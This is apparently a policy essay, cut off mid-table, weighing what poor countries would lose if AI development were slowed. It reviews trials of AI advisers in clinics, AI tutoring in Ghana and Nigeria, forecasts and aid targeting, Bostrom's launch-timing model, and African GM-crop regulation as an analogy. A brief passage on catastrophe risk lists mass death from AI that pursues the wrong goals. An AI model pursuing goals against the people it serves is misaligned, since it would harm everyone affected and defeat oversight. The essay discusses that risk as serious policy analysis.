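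The health workers said the AI improved care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic doctors to judge 59 of the cases from the written notes alone. These doctors found substantially fewer errors in the revised plans, although the physicians who had met the same 59 patients saw no clear difference. The academic doctors may have known more, particularly about the long-term dangers of high blood pressure. But the AI may also have made the plans look better on paper than they were, and if so, studies that rely on written records will overstate how much AI helps patients.

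The Kano tool's reputation for ordering too many tests is only partly fair. Its advice led workers to add 42 tests for anaemia and urinary infections, only two of which came back positive, but also to drop about 30 malaria tests in a season when hardly anyone had malaria. Some of the extra tests cost only 50 cents, so they might have been worth doing anyway. The tool's failure to identify the right people to test was a more serious problem. Of 49 patients with signs of anaemia in their blood, the original plans would have tested four and the revised plans five. The physicians also tested only four, so their decisions were an imperfect standard for judging the AI.

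Keeping a "human in the loop" is often suggested as a safeguard against bad AI advice, but it works only if the human can tell good advice from bad. People who can do that reliably need the advice less. In Kano, the workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the good ones. At Penda, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert. They considered about 92% of the advice safe or mostly safe, but thought the officer had good reason for accepting or rejecting it in only 28% of cases.

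### How rarely researchers measure effects on patients

The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The figure comes from Sautmann and Weinert (2026), who used GPT-5 to help screen more than 280,000 papers. They found 9,762 papers on AI-based health interventions, of which 17 measured these effects.

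The wording makes the gap sound a little worse than it is. The 17 studies come from a group of 57, all of which tested tools for front-line health workers, with real patients and providers, in places with few resources. That means 30% of the eligible studies measured effects on patients or care. The main shortage is of studies in real clinics in poor places.

Still, 17 studies is very few for a technology that might advise health workers on every disease they see. The World Bank calls language models in front-line care "not yet a priority", which is much more cautious in tone than Gill's foreword to the same report. *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) lists Sautmann, who also worked on the Kano study, among the report's authors. The report's caution therefore comes partly from someone who had seen one of these tools produce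 disappointing results.

### Tutoring

The results for schooling are more encouraging. Rori is a mathematics tutor that pupils use on WhatsApp, so it needs only a phone with a slow data connection. It has more than 500 short lessons and gives pupils a hint, then a worked answer, when they get stuck. People wrote the curriculum, and language models help it interpret what pupils type, but it doesn't depend on a frontier model.

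In *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024), Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues tested Rori in 11 schools in Ghana, all run by Rising Academies, the network that created it. Pupils in five schools used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study periods, and pupils in the other six did not. Over about seven months, scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 marks for pupils with Rori and by 2.1 for the others.

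Rori raised test scores by 0.36 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers compare tests marked on different scales. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile. In the median trial of an education programme in low- and middle-income countries, scores rise by 0.10 standard deviations. Each additional pupil on Rori costs about $5, so even half this effect would be excellent value.

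The true effect may well be smaller than 0.36. Henkel and colleagues assigned whole schools to use Rori or not, but analysed the results as if they had assigned each pupil separately. With only 11 schools, one excellent head teacher could account for part of the difference. Of the 336 pupils who started with Rori, 100 missed the final test, compared with 60 of 301 in the other schools, and those who missed it had started with lower marks. The remaining pupils in the two groups had almost identical starting scores, which is some reassurance. The Rori pupils may also have gained just from doing an extra hour of mathematics a week, which they could have done with a worksheet.

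The other well-known trial used a general chatbot. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025) gave pupils at nine state secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, twelve 90-minute English sessions after school over six weeks in 2024. The pupils worked in pairs on Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while teachers supplied opening prompts and kept them on task. Participants were chosen by lottery from among volunteers, and the other volunteers got no extra lessons.

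The pupils who won places scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test that De Simone and colleagues designed, but the test included questions about AI and computers, which those pupils had just spent six weeks using. The effect was 0.24 on the English questions alone and 0.21 on the schools' ordinary end-of-year English exam. The exam result seems the best guide to what they learned, because the exam was not designed around the programme.

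Only 64% of the pupils who won places in the lottery and 50% of those who lost took the final test. De Simone and colleagues found that the effect stayed positive under cautious assumptions about the missing pupils. Leaving out the largest school, however, cut the effect from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers also project that a full year of sessions could produce gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, assuming that every further session helps as much as the ones in the trial. This seems far too optimistic, since 2.2 is more than twenty times the median effect.

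The claim that pupils gained 1.5 to 2 years of schooling depends on how much pupils learn in a normal school year. In many poor countries they learn so little that a modest gain equals a long time in class. The World Bank equates a year of ordinary schooling with about 0.2 standard deviations. The programme delivered 3.2 of these years per $100, which implies a cost of roughly $50 per pupil, ten times as much as Rori.

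In Benin City, richer pupils and those with better earlier marks gained most, but weaker pupils still gained something. The AI mentor in Kenya similarly helped successful businesses, but it set back struggling ones.

Burneo and colleagues (2026) combined six trials of AI tutoring from five countries and found an average effect of 0.12, with Ghana and Nigeria near the top. The lowest result came from Türkiye, where Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave pupils an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. The pupils did better while they had the chatbot, but without it they did worse than pupils who had never used it, apparently because they had let it do the work. A version that used the same kind of AI but was designed to give hints largely avoided this problem.

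### From nine schools to a whole country

Suppose a country has a million pupils of the right age and its government copies the Benin City programme. The table starts from the 0.21 gain on the ordinary English exam. It assumes that a third of schools have working computers and internet, in line with the World Bank's figures for internet in rural African schools, and that 52% of pupils volunteer, as in the trial. The last row halves the effect, which is a guess at what would happen if ordinary officials ran the programme without researchers checking every session.

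| Step | Pupils taking part | Average gain across all million pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Every pupil gains as much as in the trial | 1,000,000 | 0.21 |
| Only a third of schools can run it | 333,000 | 0.07 |
| Only 52% of their pupils volunteer | 173,000 | 0.036 |
| The effect halves at scale | 173,000 | 0.018 |

The average gain falls by more than 90%, to about three weeks of ordinary schooling. Missed sessions don't reduce it further, because the 0.21 figure already reflects the trial's 72% attendance rate.

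Most of the loss comes from pupils who never take part, and those who do still gain. Teaching them at $50 each would cost the government under $9 million, which could well be worth paying. The government could also run the programme for longer than six weeks. Reaching the other two-thirds of schools would be much more expensive, because the trial used computer labs that the schools already had. A phone-based tutor like Rori doesn't need a lab, which may matter more than whether it teaches as well as GPT-4.

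### Forecasts for farmers

A farmer in the Indian state of Telangana has to decide what to plant, and how much to spend on seed and fertiliser, before she knows when the monsoon will arrive. She can lose most of what she spent if she expects good rains and they come late, but if she is cautious every year, she earns less in the good ones.

In an experiment, Burlig and colleagues (2025) gave some farmers in Telangana a monsoon forecast. According to the World Bank, the benefits were more than half as large as those of large-scale irrigation schemes. Sending a forecast costs far less than building canals.

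The experiment tested the value of a forecast, though, and a good forecast helps a farmer equally whether it comes from AI or a conventional weather model. AI helps by making good forecasts cheaper to produce. Conventional forecasting needs a lot of computing power every time, while an AI weather model needs it mainly for training and can then run on a laptop. Several African countries are already piloting AI weather models. Google's Flood Hub, which predicts river floods without long records from local gauges, gives 80 countries free forecasts comparable to Europe's.

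These are specialised predictive models, so a delay to the next chatbot wouldn't affect them. It is less clear how much they would help farmers in a country like Malawi. A forecast is only useful to farmers who can act on it, and those with no savings or credit can't buy more seed when good rains are forecast. Forecasts are also sometimes wrong, and a poor family that plants heavily before a bad season may not be able to recover.

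### Getting medicines and money to the right people

Clinics often run out of a medicine that other clinics have too much of. In Sierra Leone, Chung and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to decide which supplies should go where, and access to essential medicines rose by 19%, one of the best recent results from a low-income country. Only the officials who distribute the medicines had to use the system, so it didn't require patients' cooperation or a phone in every village.

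During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo wanted to send emergency payments to its poorest people but had no reliable list of who they were. Aiken and colleagues (2022) helped the government estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone records, and this method missed fewer poor people than choosing the poorest regions. The World Bank reports that these errors fell by 421%, which is probably a misprint for 4–21%, since errors can't fall by more than 100%.

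The same approach, using phone records to identify poor households, did badly in Bangladesh, where Aiken and colleagues (2025) worked on a programme for the poorest 21% of households. They visited 5,000 households to measure their consumption, then trained a model to predict it from more than 1,500 features of phone use. The model would have found only 32% of the poor households, compared with 21% for random selection and 52% for the usual method, which asks families what they own. Some poor households had no phone records, and only 45% of households thought the phone method was fair.

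The phone method avoids the cost of visiting every family to ask what they own, and that money could go to the poor. But even if the phone data were free, the visits would have to use up about 38% of the budget before the phone method got more money to poor people. So being narrow doesn't make predictive AI reliable. An X-ray contains direct evidence of tuberculosis, while a person's calling habits may be only weakly related to whether the family has enough to eat.

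### Would newer models do better?

The trials of language models may already be out of date. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer models to reason better than GPT-4o. If a current frontier model would have prevented many more treatment failures, the disappointing results from Kenya and Nigeria are weak evidence of what poor countries would lose by waiting for the next model.

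Abaluck and colleagues suspected that the AI gave poor advice because health workers had written down too little about their patients, so they gave it the physicians' descriptions of the same patients and asked again. Its advice on medical tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. The model itself was therefore probably part of the problem, and a better one should help.

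A more capable model would not help with everything. In Rwanda, Shimelash and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could decide on referrals from recordings of consultations, and nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete. A better model can prompt the health worker for a missing symptom, but it can't make her examine the patient properly or supply the right drug. Nobody has yet published a trial that gives some clinics an old model and others a current one, which would show directly how much of the benefit depends on using a frontier model.

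## What poor countries lose when access to AI is delayed

The trials leave plenty of room to disagree about what poor countries would lose if rich ones slowed AI down. The argument that they would lose a great deal has four steps:

1. AI can soon bring large gains to poor people.
2. Caution about dangerous AI postpones those gains.
3. Poor people lose most from waiting, because they have fewer substitutes for AI, such as doctors and teachers.
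4. So when rich countries choose caution, they harm the poor.

Gill comes close to making this argument in his foreword, but he never claims that caution about safety is what would delay poor countries' access to AI. That claim needs more defence than any other part of the argument.

### Why earlier technologies arrived late

The lag halved from 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity, and again to 20 for computers, so a naive extrapolation gives ten years for AI. The World Bank's explanation for why some countries gained so little from these technologies is that they lacked infrastructure, skills and institutions, and it does not include caution about safety.

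Rich countries also had to wait for the gains from electricity and computers. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before they could take full advantage of electric power, and businesses spent years reorganising their work around computers. Large gains from AI across a whole economy may therefore be slow to come everywhere. But a farmer whose phone can diagnose a diseased plant could benefit much sooner, because she only has to take a photograph.

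Gill's comparison of Britain and India shows how much a small disadvantage matters if it lasts. Britain's income per person rose from four times India's to ten times over two centuries, which required it to grow less than half a percentage point a year faster. Late adoption of technology can't explain all of this, since Britain also ruled India for much of the period. But if countries that adopt AI early keep growing slightly faster, Gill is right that latecomers could be worse off for generations.

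This argument is about falling behind other countries, though, and a worldwide pause in frontier AI would delay rich countries too. Poor countries would miss some benefits during the pause, but it wouldn't put them further behind. They might even catch up a little by making better use of existing models.

### Four kinds of delay

"Slowing down AI" can mean a pause in training frontier models, a company withholding or staggering a release, limits on open-weight models, or slow uptake within poor countries, and each of these holds back different benefits.

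During a pause in frontier training, companies would stop building models more capable than today's, but everybody could keep using the existing ones. Most of the tools that have worked well in poor countries would keep working. Besides X-ray readers and weather forecasts, these include Nuru, an offline phone app that, according to the World Bank, beat agricultural advisers at diagnosing diseased leaves. Another is Cough Against TB, an Indian tool that uses the sound of people's coughs to identify who needs a tuberculosis test. A pause would delay improvements, such as more reliable medical advice from chatbots, and any new abilities the next models would have had.

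If Gill is right that developing countries can benefit from AI without large models, they would lose rather little from a pause in frontier AI development, at least for some years.

A company can also finish a model and then offer it only to selected users. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos, which the World Bank gives as an example of how criminals can use new AI abilities to attack computer systems faster than large organisations can strengthen their defences. A restricted release therefore most obviously holds back help with cyber-defence. If the first users are all big companies in rich countries, a bank in Kampala has to wait for a tool that could find security flaws in its software. But releasing the model to everybody would also give it to criminals trying to rob the bank, so the bank would do better to ask for a place among the first users than for a faster general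 release. Governments can withhold models too, as the United States did for a few weeks in 2026 through export controls.

Limits on open-weight models would mostly affect people who adapt AI to local needs. Developers in Southeast Asia and Latin America have built on open models to make SEA-LION and Latam-GPT, which handle the regions' languages better. A clinic with a computer but no dependable internet can also run an open model locally. According to the Bank, the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, although companies have commercial as well as safety reasons to keep models closed. New limits wouldn't remove models that people have already downloaded, so the loss would start small and grow as those models became outdated. A company also can't take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, so some caution is easier to justify for open models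 than for a chatbot that the company can switch off.

Slow local uptake delays the benefits of all AI tools, including those that have existed for years. Firms in the World Bank's survey that don't use AI mostly cite lack of knowledge and high costs. More than 80 countries had published national AI strategies by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only low-income country, out of 25, that had. A strategy doesn't itself provide internet access, but the lack of strategies suggests that few of these governments are ready to buy and run AI systems. They won't become ready just because AI companies in California release models faster.

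Some local delay is worthwhile. A British model for identifying patients who probably had COVID-19 did much worse on data from Vietnam, where the patients were different. A tool that checks eyes for diabetic damage rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training pictures. A few months of testing can catch such problems before a government buys a tool for every clinic. Developing countries sometimes choose caution for other reasons too. The Philippines temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok over sexually explicit images until its owner added stronger safeguards.

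### What a frontier pause would still cost

Developers typically make a small model by adapting a larger one, or by training it to come close to the larger one's performance. A pause in training frontier models might therefore do little harm to a rural clinic this year but more in five years, because developers would lack the larger models they needed to make better small ones.

The price of using AI at a given level of ability has fallen steeply since 2022, while frontier models have improved. But a ban on training more capable models needn't stop engineers from making existing abilities cheaper. In the Nairobi trial of an AI adviser for clinical officers, the model cost only 4 cents a patient, so further price cuts would save the clinics little.

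The case is stronger for languages. Lelapa AI, an African company, trained its InkubaLM model from scratch in five African languages, and the World Bank reports that SEA-LION sometimes does better in Southeast Asian languages than the largest models. So a chatbot that speaks Hausa doesn't have to be a frontier model. But somebody has to pay for the local alternative and collect text to train it on, whereas a general improvement in frontier models can reach Hausa speakers without anyone in Nigeria paying for it.

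A pause could hurt poor countries most by delaying new drugs and crops. Little effort goes into curing the diseases of people who can't pay, so a poor country might gain a great deal from AI that made research cheap. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) doubts that AI just short of human-level general ability would quickly reduce the world's death rate, because new medicines must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach everyone who needs them.

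If a pause delays the discovery of a malaria drug by a year, patients get the drug a year later, even if the trials take eight years. Patients would lose nothing if promising drugs were already waiting for places in trials, because the new drug would only have joined the queue. The same reasoning applies to a drought-resistant crop that needs several seasons of field trials.

### Why waiting may cost poor people more

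Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, compared with 15 in high-income countries. An AI tool that works equally well in rich and poor countries therefore does more good in the poor ones. If a medical chatbot arrives a year late, someone in rural Malawi may have nobody to consult in the meantime, while someone in London can see a doctor.

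However, a village without a doctor often also lacks electricity and a reliable supply of medicines, so the people with the most to gain from a working AI tool may be the least likely to get one. The claim that the poor lose most from waiting therefore applies better to people who have a phone but no doctor than to people who have neither.

Bostrom makes a more radical case for haste. Considering only the interests of people alive now, he compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and the average person has roughly 40 years left. If superintelligence allowed medicine to keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy unless the chance that it would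 kill everyone exceeded 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of about 40 years.

Waiting can still make sense, because safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when another year's wait would cost as much in ordinary deaths as it would save in reduced risk. The formula is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the initial risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, someone who expects to live another 40 years should want to wait 3.2 years. Someone with 30 years left should want to wait 2.0 years, and someone with ten years left shouldn't want to wait at all.

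Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier AI launch. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap between rich and poor in remaining years of life, but he thinks the gap persists. People with a low quality of life also have less to lose. If we give extra weight to helping the worst off, as many philosophers think we should, the best launch date is even earlier.

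The model assumes that everyone gets the new medicine as soon as the launch succeeds. People in poor countries have little reason to expect that, given the history of steam, electricity and COVID-19 vaccines. If the medicine offers 1,400 years of life, a 20-year lag hardly matters, because even a half chance of surviving to receive it outweighs nearly everything else. But if superintelligence would only raise a person's remaining life expectancy from 30 years to 50, the same formula implies that she should want the launch delayed by about six years. If the medicine would also take 20 years to reach her country, she should want a delay of about eight years, because she would share the risk at launch but get the benefit only 20 years later.

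Averages also don't show who lives and who dies. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe in his model could instead represent the expected share of humanity that dies. The calculation is the same whether everyone faces a 50% chance of death or half of humanity is certain to die so that the other half can live for centuries. Most of us would see a large moral difference between the two cases, especially if the survivors were mainly rich. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

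Bostrom leaves aside broader questions about who gains, such as whether citizens of the country leading AI development would benefit more than others. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. His rough advice is to move quickly until the technology is ready, then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it, because researchers can learn most about safety from the finished system. Someone who accepts this should object more to a pause in frontier training than to a company delaying a finished model's release for a few months of tests.

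### Genetically modified crops in Africa

In one well-known case, rich countries' caution may have kept a useful technology from poor ones. Paarlberg (2008), in *Starved for Science*, argued that wealthy societies had become well fed with the help of agricultural science, turned against it, and then exported their opposition to Africa, where farmers needed better seeds. His main example was genetically modified (GM) crops, which scientists have altered, for instance, to resist insects or drought.

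*Biosafety regulatory frameworks in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Sweden* lists five ways in which Paarlberg thinks Europe exerted this influence: aid, technical help with writing safety rules, campaigns by European pressure groups, trade, and cultural ties that date from colonial rule. In the case of trade, an African government that allowed GM crops risked losing customers in Europe, where shoppers preferred food without them and could afford to choose it. Ipinyomi, Aliyu and colleagues (2026), in *Genetically modified crops in Africa*, report that fears about exports contributed to Egypt's restrictive approach, and that Ethiopia worried about its reputation for organic produce. In 2002, during a food crisis, Zambia refused GM maize that donors had sent as food aid. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* treats southern African governments' response to that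 aid as an example of European influence.

Kenya banned imports of GM food in 2012 and lifted the ban ten years later, but opponents kept the matter in court until November 2024. Uganda has approved more than 17 field experiments with GM crops but still has no law that would let farmers grow them commercially. South Africans have eaten GM food for over two decades, and Ipinyomi and colleagues find no documented harm to health, so the fear now looks unfounded, at least for human health.

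Wesseler, Smart and colleagues estimated the losses from such delays in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2017). They added up farmers' extra income, consumers' savings from lower prices and the value of better child nutrition, assuming that farmers' adoption of each crop would rise gradually to 40% of its potential market after 20 years. A one-year delay to insect-resistant cowpea would cost Nigeria $33–46 million and lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. A one-year delay to disease-resistant bananas would cost Uganda, the only low-income country with a very large loss, $57–97 million.

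The estimates for lives in Nigeria span a thirtyfold range, so we should be wary of quoting the upper figure alone. The estimate depends on how quickly and widely farmers adopt the crop, and on how much a few extra calories reduce malnutrition. The study also treats only the risks as uncertain and the benefits as known, although new seeds can disappoint. Farmers in Burkina Faso liked the yields of GM cotton, but the country's cotton companies abandoned it because its fibres were too short, which lowered its price.

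Wesseler and colleagues also help explain why regulators wait so readily. If a decision is hard to reverse and waiting brings information, a regulator can reasonably wait even when expected benefits exceed expected costs. In their model, about 68 cents of feared harm is enough to justify postponing a dollar of benefit. They think this makes it too easy for a crop's opponents to delay it by raising doubts. But the reasoning is sound if the doubts are reasonable, and it applies fairly strongly to open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

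Critics dispute how much of the delay came from Europe. *Biosafety regulatory frameworks in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Sweden* points out that African laws differ from one another and mostly refer to international biodiversity agreements instead of copying European Union rules. Africans also had their own reasons for caution, including distrust of multinational seed companies. Local opposition occurs outside Africa too. *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms* reports that in 2021 the Philippines approved golden rice, which is enriched to prevent vitamin A deficiency. A court stopped it in 2024 after farmers and scientists petitioned against it.

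Scoones and Glover (2009), in *Africa's biotechnology battle*, object that Paarlberg dismissed other methods that had worked well in Africa, such as better management of pests and soil. If a farmer can get half the benefit of a GM seed from such methods, she loses only the other half when the seed is delayed. Similarly, the loss from a late AI tutor depends on what else a school could do with the money.

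Approval doesn't guarantee use, either. Ghana has approved an insect-resistant cowpea, but Ipinyomi and colleagues report that shortages of certified seed and advice now limit its use. *Opportunities for Orphan Crops* estimates that a five-year delay in research and regulation would cut the rate of return on a disease-resistant cassava project in Uganda from 98% to 36%. A five-year delay in adoption by farmers would cut it nearly as much, to 46%.

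European caution about GM crops also didn't stop every poor country from growing them. Sudan, a low-income country, approved a Chinese variety of insect-resistant cotton in 2012, and by 2020–21 GM varieties covered about 98% of its cotton land. It probably helped that people don't eat cotton fibre, but Sudan also had a supplier outside Europe and America. Poor countries could likewise turn to Chinese open-weight models if American companies became more cautious, unless China did the same.

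The comparison between GM crops and AI is imperfect. People in Malawi can use a chatbot without waiting for their government to approve it, and European supermarkets won't refuse beans grown with a chatbot's advice, so most of the ways that caution about GM crops spread to Africa don't apply to AI. But African governments could always have approved GM crops, as South Africa did in 1997, and they would have no such choice if American and Chinese companies stopped training frontier models.

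### A worked example of delay cost

The loss from caution is the number of people a tool would reach each year, times its effect on each person, times the years of delay, times the share of the delay that caution causes. The effect has to be how much more the tool would help each person than whatever they use in the meantime. Otherwise we would count a delayed improvement to a chatbot as if people had no chatbot at all.

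In a hypothetical country of 20 million people, each person visits a clinic once a year. Two million of these visits take place in clinics with computers and reliable internet, and another three million in clinics with computers but poor internet. An AI adviser that uses an existing model prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 visits, the central estimate from the Nairobi trial. A better model would prevent seven, which is a guess, so waiting for it means two more failures per 1,000 visits. Clinics take four years to adopt either model once it is available.

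| Cause of delay | Visits a year | Failures per 1,000 visits | Years late | Share due to caution | Failures due to caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow uptake of an existing model | 2 million | 5 | 4 | None | 0 |
| One-year pause in frontier training | 2 million | 2 | 5 | 1/5 | 4,000 |
| Six-month hold on a finished model | 2 million | 2 | 4.5 | 1/9 | 2,000 |
| Three-year limit on new open-weight models | 3 million | 2 | 7 | 3/7 | 18,000 |

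Slow uptake of the existing model, which is not a result of caution, leads to 40,000 treatment failures over the four years, ten times as many as the frontier pause causes. Of the precautions considered here, the open-weight limit does the most harm because it lasts longest and affects clinics that can't use an online model instead.

These figures depend on the Nairobi trial's estimate and on when clinics start preparing. The trial's plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so each year without the existing adviser could mean anywhere from 26,000 extra failures to 2,000 fewer. The table also assumes that clinics start preparing only when the better model appears. If they spend the pause installing computers and testing the adviser with an existing model, the pause may add little or nothing to the delay.

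Delaying a medical breakthrough could change the result completely. Suppose a new malaria drug would save 100,000 lives a year, and a one-year pause in frontier training delays it by a year. That would be far worse than everything in the table, since most treatment failures aren't fatal. If there is a 5% chance that the pause delays such a drug, the expected loss is 5,000 lives. Nobody has a good basis for choosing 5% over 0.5% or 50%, which would make the expected loss 500 or 50,000 lives.

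## How an AI catastrophe would fall on poor countries

To compare the harm from delaying AI with the harm from missing a danger, we need a rough estimate of how many people in poor countries an AI disaster would kill. That number depends a good deal on the kind of disaster. Extinction would kill everyone in every country, though the average Malawian would lose more years of life than the average Norwegian because Malawians are younger.

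Past disasters have killed a much larger share of people in some countries than in others, and an AI catastrophe short of extinction could do the same. For each kind of catastrophe, we can ask how likely it is to reach a low-income country and how much harm it would do there. Abungu and colleagues expect six kinds of harm from highly capable AI: lost export income, deadlier wars, more durable dictatorships, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and mass death from AI that pursues the wrong goals. The first concerns jobs and trade, which could suffer without any catastrophe. The evidence for the other five varies a lot.

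### What experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, and showed them each other's answers and reasons between rounds. On average, the experts gave a 21% chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and a 12% chance if they took cost-effective precautions. They thought AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable, and that AI developers and governments were most responsible for preventing harm.

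The experts' ratings provide little evidence about poor countries. The experts rated types of people and industries but weren't asked to compare rich countries with poor ones, and 79% of them came from Europe or North America.

The definition of a catastrophe also suits rich countries better. Its examples included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A low-income country of 20 million people has a national income of at most about $23 billion a year, so it could lose four years of income without reaching the financial threshold. In the United States, $100 billion is about 0.3% of a year's output. Because financial losses alone can meet the definition, the 21% chance of catastrophe includes events without mass death. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters,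 such as one that kills 800 million people.

### An engineered pandemic

AI could help someone with little training in biology make a dangerous pathogen. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they couldn't rule this out in testing.

Once a contagious disease is spreading, it will very probably reach poor countries. *Back to the Future* (Short, Kedzierska and van de Sandt, 2018) reports that the 1918 influenza had reached almost every country by the end of that year, even though people then travelled by ship and train. *High SARS-CoV-2 seroincidence but low excess COVID mortality in Sierra Leone* describes a survey in which blood tests indicated that about 84% of people had caught COVID-19 by April 2022. Differences in countries' exposure to a catastrophic pandemic therefore come mostly from how vulnerable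 they are once the disease arrives.

The 1918 pandemic is the best evidence that poverty makes people more vulnerable. *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (Murray, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) compared death records from countries, American states and Indian provinces. The pandemic killed 0.25% of people in Wisconsin and 7.8% in India's Central Provinces and Berar, a 31-fold difference (CIDRAP News, *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million*, 2006). Income explained about half of the variation in death rates. A place with 10% more income per person had a death rate 9–10% lower.

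Murray and colleagues applied this pattern to the world of 2004 and estimated that a similar virus would kill 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries. Developing countries had roughly 85% of the world's population, so they would have had about 85% of the deaths even if the virus had killed the same share of people everywhere. The estimate still implies that someone in a developing country would have been about four times as likely to die as someone in a rich one. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 11% of the world's people and would have had 29% of the deaths.

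The estimate for rich countries may be too low. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, pointed out that it was based on a death rate only a third of what those countries suffered in 1918, which he considered rather optimistic. Murray and colleagues expected 297,000 American deaths, while the US government estimated 1.9 million. The government's figure would mean that about 0.65% of Americans would die, compared with 1.1% of people in developing countries, and would more than halve the gap. But Ferguson thought the figures for poor countries might be optimistic too, since 35 million people worldwide had HIV, which didn't exist in 1918.

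The historical records are also unreliable. *Influenza activity in Saint Joseph, Missouri 1910-1923* gives Denmark a death rate of 0.2%, and Short and colleagues give it twice that. Their rate of 44.5% for Cameroon is hard to believe. Still, the link with income also appears within Singapore, where the disease infected a smaller share of Europeans and better-off Asians than of poorer residents, according to *Influenza Pandemics in Singapore, a Tropical, Globally Connected City*.

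Wealth was not the only influence on death rates in the 1918 influenza pandemic. Western Samoa lost 236 of every 1,000 people, while nearby American Samoa had no deaths because its governor kept ships out. A poor place with few entry points can sometimes stop a disease from arriving. This would be much harder for most low-income countries, which have long land borders that people cross on foot.

Poverty would make it harder to treat the sick in a pandemic. *Major Issues and Challenges of Influenza Pandemic Preparedness in Developing Countries* (Oshitani, Kamigaki and Suzuki, 2008) estimates that if 35% of people fell ill, influenza patients would need about 21% of hospital beds in an average rich country and 79% in an average low-income one. The figure for low-income countries is probably too low, because it assumes that patients there would be no sicker than Americans. Buying enough of the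 antiviral drug oseltamivir to treat a quarter of the population would cost 0.11% of a rich country's annual health spending and nearly 13% of a low-income country's.

### Why COVID-19 was different

COVID-19 apparently didn't hit the poorest countries hardest, although the 1918 flu pandemic suggested it would. The best measure is excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, because many countries tested few people. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated 14.83 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The Pan American Health Organization's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* places 53% of the excess deaths in lower-middle-income countries, 28% in upper-middle-income countries, 15% in high-income countries and 4% in low-income countries,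 which had about 9% of the world's people. India alone accounted for almost a third of the total.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, deaths rose by an estimated 8% in Africa, compared with 22% in the Americas. But only six of the 47 countries in the World Health Organization's African region had national monthly death counts for the pandemic, so Msemburi and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate deaths in most of the others. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pools published studies, estimates 35 extra deaths per 100,000 people in Africa, with a plausible range from 42 fewer to 113 more. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* puts the worldwide toll at 18.2 million, higher than Msemburi and colleagues' estimate, and lists southern Africa among the worst-hit regions.

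Missing records don't seem to be the whole explanation. In Sierra Leone, where most people caught the virus, the survey found few extra deaths, most of them among older people.

The most likely reason is age. Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues found that an infected person in a developing country was about twice as likely to die as someone of the same age in a rich country. This gap was widest among the young, according to Quartz's *Covid was twice as deadly in poor countries*. But developing countries have fewer old people, so their overall fatality rate was roughly the same. Brookings' *COVID-19 is a developing country pandemic* likewise argued that higher infection and fatality rates may have cancelled out the whole advantage of a younger population.

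That is plausible for middle-income countries, but the poorest countries have even younger populations. *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates* (Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues, 2020) used only age, sex and existing illnesses to predict that the virus would kill 0.11% of infected people in western Africa and 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. The paper treated the African figure as a minimum because it did not account for worse hospitals.

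A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the disease. Suppose a COVID-like virus kills 0.1% of infected people under 65 and 5% of those over 65 in a rich country, and kills at twice those rates in poorer countries. Suppose a second virus kills 1% of infected people of all ages in the rich country and 2% in poorer countries.

| Hypothetical country | Share of people over 65 | Deaths from COVID-like virus | Deaths from virus that kills at all ages |
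|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 20% | 1.08% | 1% |
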